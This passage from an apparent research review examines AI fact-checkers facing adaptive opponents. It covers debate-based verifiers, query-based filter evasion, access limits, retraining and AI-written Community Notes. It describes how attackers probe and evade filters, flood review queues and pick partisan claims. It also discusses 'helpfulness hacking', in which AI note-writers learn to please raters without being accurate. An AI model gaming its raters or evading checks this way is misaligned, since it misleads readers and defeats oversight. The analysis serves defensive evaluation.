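The evidence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is weaker than its title suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, and about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and stayed at around 50% with a single adviser. But guessing would give 50%, and the percentages imply that the debate group had only about 90 judges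 and the other group about 80. The 9-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

AI judges given no instructions about what to believe had mixed results after reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be chance), and the small Gemma 3 model's fell from 72% to 48%. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a debate will improve an automated fact-checker. For human judges, combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy.

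People can also be persuaded by the wrong features of an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias, and few mentioned noticing it.

### A fact-checker built from a debate

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ED2D, a system that combines debate with retrieved evidence. Like SALF's detector, ED2D has two teams of language-model agents argue over whether a claim is true. Partway through the debate, it picks out up to five important names or concepts in the claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral. The teams use these passages in their arguments, and a panel of AI judges then scores both sides.

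The panel gives points for factuality, reliable sources and reasoning, but also for clarity and ethical considerations, which have little to do with whether a claim is true. In one published example, about whether flushing a toilet with the lid open releases germs into the air, the judges partly credited the winning side for appealing to the precautionary principle, which may be a good reason to close the lid but isn't evidence about germs. The scoring also rules out a tie, so ED2D must always answer "real" or "fake". *Tool-MAD* (2026), a similar system, lets its judge answer that there isn't enough information.

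The table shows accuracy on Chinese social media posts (Weibo21), an older collection of English news, and 448 claims that Snopes reviewed in the first half of 2025. All the systems except RoBERTa use GPT-4o.

| System | Weibo21 | English news | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 67.1% | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o with evidence | 74.3% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Simple debate with evidence | 78.5% | 77.2% | 70.7% |
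| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 79.8% | 81.2% | 75.3% |
| ED2D without evidence | 82.2% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| ED2D | 83.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |

Adding evidence to the full debate raised its score by 1 to 4 points. On the Snopes claims, a simple debate with evidence was barely better than one model with the same kind of evidence, so ED2D's advantage must come largely from its more elaborate procedure. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, came within 3 points of ED2D on the same claims. With 448 claims, that gap could be due to chance.

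### When the verdict is wrong

Han and colleagues then tested how ED2D's explanations affected 200 people, each of whom judged ten true and ten false claims. Half saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and half saw claims it had misjudged. Within each half, groups of 25 saw no explanation, ED2D's verdict and full debate, the Snopes article, or both. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly.

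| Claims | No explanation | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was right, it was nearly as persuasive as the professional fact-checkers at Snopes. On a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), it lowered average belief in false claims from 3.46 to 2.85, and Snopes lowered it to 2.77. When ED2D wrongly called false claims true, it raised belief from 3.80 to 4.44 and made people more willing to share them. People who saw both ED2D's explanation and the Snopes article judged these claims more accurately than those who saw neither, but less accurately than those who read only the Snopes article. The participants knew that some explanations might come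 from an unreliable AI, and they earned bonuses for accuracy.

When a claim was false, a correct verdict from ED2D raised readers' accuracy by 17 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18. So readers followed ED2D's verdicts about equally whether they were right or wrong, and the debate did little to help them recognise ED2D's mistakes.

ED2D's overall benefit depends on how often it is right. It correctly judged about 81% of the false Snopes claims and 74% of the true ones. If the claims in the experiment were typical, its explanations would raise readers' accuracy by about 8 points on average, compared with about 21 for Snopes. A persuader could remove much of that benefit. If it got ED2D to accept a third of the false claims it now rejects, the gain on false claims would fall from about 10 points to 1. A persuader could also look for false claims that ED2D already accepts and circulate them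 with its verdict attached.

A fact-checker can become a persuader if its developer keeps whichever style of explanation changes the most minds. ED2D's developers designed it to be persuasive but didn't train it on readers' reactions. If a developer did so and tested the styles only on claims the system had judged correctly, each change would look like progress, even though it might also make the system's mistakes more convincing. The political chatbots also became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. A better test would include claims the system had misjudged, and favour explanations that persuade readers when the verdict is right but let them see when it is wrong.

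The experiment can't show whether readers responded to the arguments or just to the verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone. The comparison with the COVID-19 study suggests the verdict matters. People in that study became more accurate after hearing both sides and deciding for themselves. Readers of ED2D also saw both sides, but with a winner already declared, which may have made the system more like a single adviser. Researchers could test this by showing some readers the same debates without the verdict.

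## Running a fact-checker that opponents can study

After building a verifier, a developer has to decide who may use it, how much it should explain, how often to retrain it and when it should decline to answer. These choices matter because opponents can learn from every verdict.

### How many tries an attacker needs

Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who knows none of the weights and can only send messages to a test account and see which arrive. The spammer has an advertisement that the filter blocks and an innocent message that it lets through, and wants to get the advertisement through with as few changes as possible.

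In this method, the spammer starts with the innocent message and counts each difference from the advertisement as one change. The spammer undoes changes one at a time, as long as the message still gets past the filter, then looks for single changes that can replace two others. When neither step works any more, the disguised advertisement has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change could replace the spammer's two least effective ones, so the spammer could have continued. The proof covers filters that, like naive Bayes, add up a weight for each word.

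The spammer never works out those weights, so a filter can be easy to evade even if it is practically impossible to reconstruct. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does this quickly for every large filter.

They tried the method on two kinds of filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The table gives the median number of test messages the spammer had to send.

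| Words the spammer could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. These figures leave out the runs in which the spammer couldn't find a starting point, which were 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter. Another pair of messages would probably have solved that.

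Using only common words cut the number of tests by about 90%, while the median number of changes needed to disguise a message rose only from 23 to 34 against naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 against the other filter. A spammer who can guess which changes are worth trying therefore needs far fewer tests. Language models are good at producing plausible rewordings, which probably helps explain why attacks on complete fact-checking systems worked with only ten rewrites per claim.

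### Limiting access

Suppose a fact-checker allows each account 100 checks a day. This limit doesn't slow an attacker who needs only ten checks, and it slows one who needs 9,000 only if accounts are hard to get, because 9,000 checks would take 90 days with one account but one day with 90 accounts.

A limit on rewrites of the same claim would be more useful. If the fact-checker recognises a rewording of a claim it has already judged, it can repeat the earlier verdict, no matter which account asks. The attacker then gains nothing from trying again, and honest users who ask about the same rumour get consistent answers. But a system that matches claims too loosely, treating "30 days" and "50 days" as the same claim about the plover's eggs, will give one of them the wrong verdict. An early mistake would also persist until somebody corrected it.

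Access can also depend on a user's record. The social network X does this for AI programs that write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post if enough volunteers with different views rate them helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), some of whom help run the system, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new program has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes before volunteers see its work. Its daily allowance then depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that volunteers found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. To watch ratings arrive in real time, a program needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the past 90 days. An opponent who wants this feedback has to write many helpful notes first, though accurate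 notes on easy subjects might be enough.

None of these limits helps if the attacker can practise on a copy, as Carlini and Wagner did successfully with altered images. X has published the code and instructions for its note-writing program, so an opponent can study much of it without querying it.

### Reasons that readers can check

Keeping the fact-checker secret would make it harder for opponents to practice against it, but would also hide the reasons that readers need. An example in *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) shows how much a good explanation reveals to opponents. Caulfield built an AI agent that checks photos and links to its sources. One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game for the PlayStation 2. The agent pointed out that the shelf behind them held Xbox copies of the game, which didn't reach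 North American stores until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years.

Readers can check both reasons, but a forger can also learn from them. The forger can leave the Xbox copies out of the next fake but can't change what Gomez said in 2011, so explanations based on outside evidence help an opponent less than explanations that point to flaws in the fake.

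A developer can publish the evidence and reasoning but withhold details that few readers could use, such as exact scores, thresholds and the words that most influenced the verdict. Withholding these only slows an attacker down, since the ten-rewrite attacks needed only the verdicts.

Delaying the release of data is another compromise. X publishes Community Notes data in bulk, but releases the outcomes of notes 48 hours late. Researchers lose almost nothing by waiting two days, while an attacker who had to wait that long after each attempt could make only 15 successive attempts a month. In practice the delay gives less protection, because anyone can see sooner whether a note has appeared under a particular post. Complete secrecy would also have shut out researchers, and much of what outsiders know about AI-written notes comes from these data.

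### How often to retrain

Suppose a newly trained fact-checker misses 10% of false claims. As opponents learn its weaknesses, its miss rate rises by 4 percentage points a day, up to a maximum of 50%. Each retraining brings the rate back to 10%.

| Time between retrainings | Misses just before retraining | Average misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 30% | 20% |
| 10 days | 50% | 30% |
| 30 days | 50% | 43% |

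When the fact-checker is retrained every 30 days, its miss rate averages 30% for the first 10 days and stays at 50% for the other 20. A developer who tested it only on release days would measure a 10% miss rate on all three schedules.

Until misses reach the ceiling, their average in percent is

$$10 + \frac{rT}{2},$$

where $r$ is the daily rise in percentage points and $T$ is the number of days between retrainings. Halving $r$ therefore helps as much as halving $T$. If limits on access slowed the rise to 2 points a day, retraining every 10 days would give an average of 20%, the same as retraining every 5 days without the limits.

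The example assumes that opponents have to start again after each retraining. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge needed to beat a frequently retrained filter today would still be useful tomorrow. The answer depends partly on how quickly the developer can get labels. Hotmail's volunteers supplied new labels every day, but a fact-checker needs somebody to find out what is true. If that takes three days, and the tricks that opponents find in the meantime still work on the new version, each cycle starts at 22% instead of 10%. Retraining every 5 days then gives an average of 32%, which is worse than retraining every 10 days with immediate labels. Rushing the labels could be worse still, because the fact-checker would be trained on any wrong ones.

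### When most flagged posts are true

Because most posts aren't false, a fact-checker that scans everything people post can also make more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts are false, and that the fact-checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It makes 180 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so only 27% of its flags are right. If evasion cuts its catch rate to 60%, it makes 120 correct flags and the same 490 wrong ones, so only about one flag in five is right.

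The fact-checker can abstain (decline to give a verdict) when it is unsure. Suppose it is confident about 140 of the 670 flags, and 120 of those are correct. The developer could publish only the 140 confident flags, or could also send the other 530 posts to human reviewers who judge 95% of them correctly. Suppose also that evasion removes 60 of the 120 correct confident flags and changes nothing else.

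| What the developer publishes | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Correct flags after evasion | Share correct after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 180 | 490 | 27% | 120 | 20% |
| Confident flags only | 120 | 20 | 86% | 60 | 75% |
| Confident flags and those reviewers confirm | 177 | 44 | 80% | 117 | 73% |

Abstaining makes the published flags much more reliable, but the fact-checker then catches only 60% of false posts, or 30% when opponents evade it. Human review recovers most of the loss, though the 530 reviews would take about 88 hours at ten minutes each.

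Reviewers can't help with the 80 false posts that get past the fact-checker after evasion, because nobody sends those posts to them. The developer could have people check a random sample of unflagged posts, but a sample of 500 would contain only about one false post before evasion and about four after it. Chance could easily hide a change between counts this small, so the developer would need much larger samples or a separate test with known false claims.

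Opponents can also take advantage of abstention by making claims too vague to judge. Or they might post thousands of borderline claims to fill the reviewers' queue, so that the reviewers never get to the one that matters.

### Fact-checkers at work in 2025 and 2026

*What's the harm?* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. These falsehoods don't all deserve the same effort. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, analyses 112 examples from January 2025 to March 2026. It classes 46 of them (41%) as having a substantive potential to contribute to specific harms, such as social unrest, fraud or damage to people's health, and the other 66 as having little or none. The examples are not a random sample, so the shares may not hold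 for AI-generated falsehoods in general. These figures can help an organisation decide where to send its reviewers, but they don't show whether the makers of the falsehoods adapt to fact checks.

Publishing a correction also doesn't mean that automated systems will use it. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and multiple models repeated misinformation before and after the charity had written about it. These questions test whether chatbots take up new evidence, which they would need to do even if opponents never changed tactics.

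Caulfield tuned the photo-checking agent on a couple of hundred examples, then left it to check 82 new photos from X overnight. Many of the resulting reports drew on older fact checks of the same or similar pictures. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark that some AI image tools add, so Caulfield checked for it by hand in a couple of cases, which took about 30 seconds. Caulfield calls the reports brilliant and expects all fact-checkers to be supervising such systems by mid-2027, but says people still need to validate the output. The article gives no error rate. The people who posted the photos had presumably never seen the agent's verdicts, so the trial provides little evidence of how the agent would perform against forgers who have.

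*Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes a study by Washington University and the California Institute of Technology that tried to protect readers from false claims before they saw them. The researchers recruited 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 election and assigned each to one of five rumours, such as one about voting machines. Some read a short AI-written article that warned them about the rumour and gave accurate information, while others read about an unrelated subject. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those without the warning and fell slightly among those with it. The warning's effect was smaller a week later but had not disappeared.

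The persuasive articles in that study were adapted from real ones on the website Breitbart, and nobody revised them to answer the warnings. The researchers could test the effect of such revisions by letting a persuader read each warning and rewrite the article. Warnings might still work fairly well, because election rumours tend to reuse a few plots. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, lists dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines among the plots that return year after year with new details.

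DiResta's program drafts Community Notes about US elections, and DiResta approves each one before submission. Finding evidence has been unexpectedly hard, because state and local government websites often block automated visitors. The program then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

*One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that tracks influence operations, describes a Russian campaign that registered three imitation news sites in May 2025 and left them unused for 17 months before elections in the United States, Israel and France. A fact-checker that distrusted only new websites would probably have missed them. The campaign also spread its posts by quoting them without adding any text, so that keyword searches wouldn't find the copies. Google has indexed the fake articles, and Alethea warns that chatbots may cite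 them. These opponents clearly adapt to monitoring, but individual posts drew little genuine engagement, and the report doesn't show how often the tactics would fool a fact-checker.

### Notes selected by readers' ratings

Community Notes comes closest to a continuing contest between AI writers and a verifier. Volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones to display. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its central formula, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$:

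$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, $i_u$ is how generously this user rates, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose 80% of raters lean left and 20% lean right. The first of two notes seems helpful to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and the second to 70% of each. The first note would win a simple vote by 74% to 70%. The algorithm prefers the second because it attributes much of the first note's support to viewpoint and treats that note roughly as if 50% of each side had found it helpful.

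This rule blocks many one-sided notes, but it also blocks accurate notes that one side rejects. DiResta describes a case in which influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this, and both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none received enough agreement to appear. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false midterm claims examined (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). A persuader can therefore avoid correction by choosing claims that already divide people along party lines.

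Meta has also replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with a system of this kind. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the system's performance in the midterms and found that amateurs behave differently from professionals.

#### What the ratings reward

Li and colleagues proposed letting AI programs write notes while only people rate them. They also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a program learns to write notes that please raters without being accurate. X's own program is under strong pressure to please raters. Miller and colleagues explain that one of its models was trained on what people had previously found helpful. The program writes up to three drafts with each model, keeps the one predicted to be received best, discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and deletes submitted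 notes if early ratings are poor.

In June 2026, the program considered 682,889 posts from the largest list that X supplies. It drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, and X displayed notes on 946 after volunteers rated them. Being this selective saves volunteers' time but misses useful corrections. The list included 73% of the posts on which a human-written note was displayed, and the program's initial filter reduced that to 56%.

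Some of the program's checks concern evidence. One compares images of the post with images of the cited pages, and if a note says a photo is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same photo. But volunteers' ratings decide which notes appear, so the effect of this selection depends on what they rate highly.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, give the best evidence on that. Over three months, their AI writer submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. It skipped about 29% of the posts it received because they seemed unlikely to mislead, and about another 7% for lack of evidence. Politically moderate raters scored its notes about 10 percentage points higher than human ones, and raters further from the centre favoured them by less. The advantage was less visible when the same person rated an AI note and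 a human note on the same post. The two notes tied in 71% of those comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 16%, and the human note was rated higher in 13%.

Raters could also say what they liked or disliked. They praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes (58% against 51%), and among critical ratings, fewer called AI notes argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But critics called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%). The AI notes also cited websites with better records for accuracy, so their advantage wasn't only in tone. Their most distinctive fault was correcting posts that didn't need it, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

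R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that volunteers' ratings led X to display 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. That comparison overstates the AI writers' advantage, because they mostly choose from posts that users have already reported. In Li and Bakker's sample, X displayed 13% of AI notes and 18% of human notes, largely because the AI notes arrived later and received fewer ratings. Most notes of both kinds never receive enough ratings for a decision.

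People can also suggest improvements to an AI-written note. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the most useful suggestions challenge a claim, criticise a source or add context. But people take longer to agree on the resulting notes, which gives the original post more time to spread.

#### Whether anyone has measured accuracy or adaptation

A high rating doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers in September 2025, so the figure can't show whether selecting AI notes for high ratings has since affected their accuracy. X could find out by having professional fact-checkers judge a random sample of displayed notes every month without knowing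 who wrote them. If ratings rose while accuracy stayed the same or fell, the AI writers would be learning to please the volunteers who rate the notes.

These studies also don't measure how well the system works against opponents who adapt. Miller and colleagues paused all updates to their program during the four weeks of measurement, and they mainly measured whether volunteers found its notes helpful. Li and Bakker also measured ratings, not whether people who post false claims learned to avoid notes. Opponents could also try to influence the notes, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to an investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

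X could test this on a private copy of the system with volunteers. Outside testers would get a fixed number of attempts to keep a correction off a false post or to get a misleading note displayed. X could repeat the test after every update to see whether the testers needed more attempts than before.
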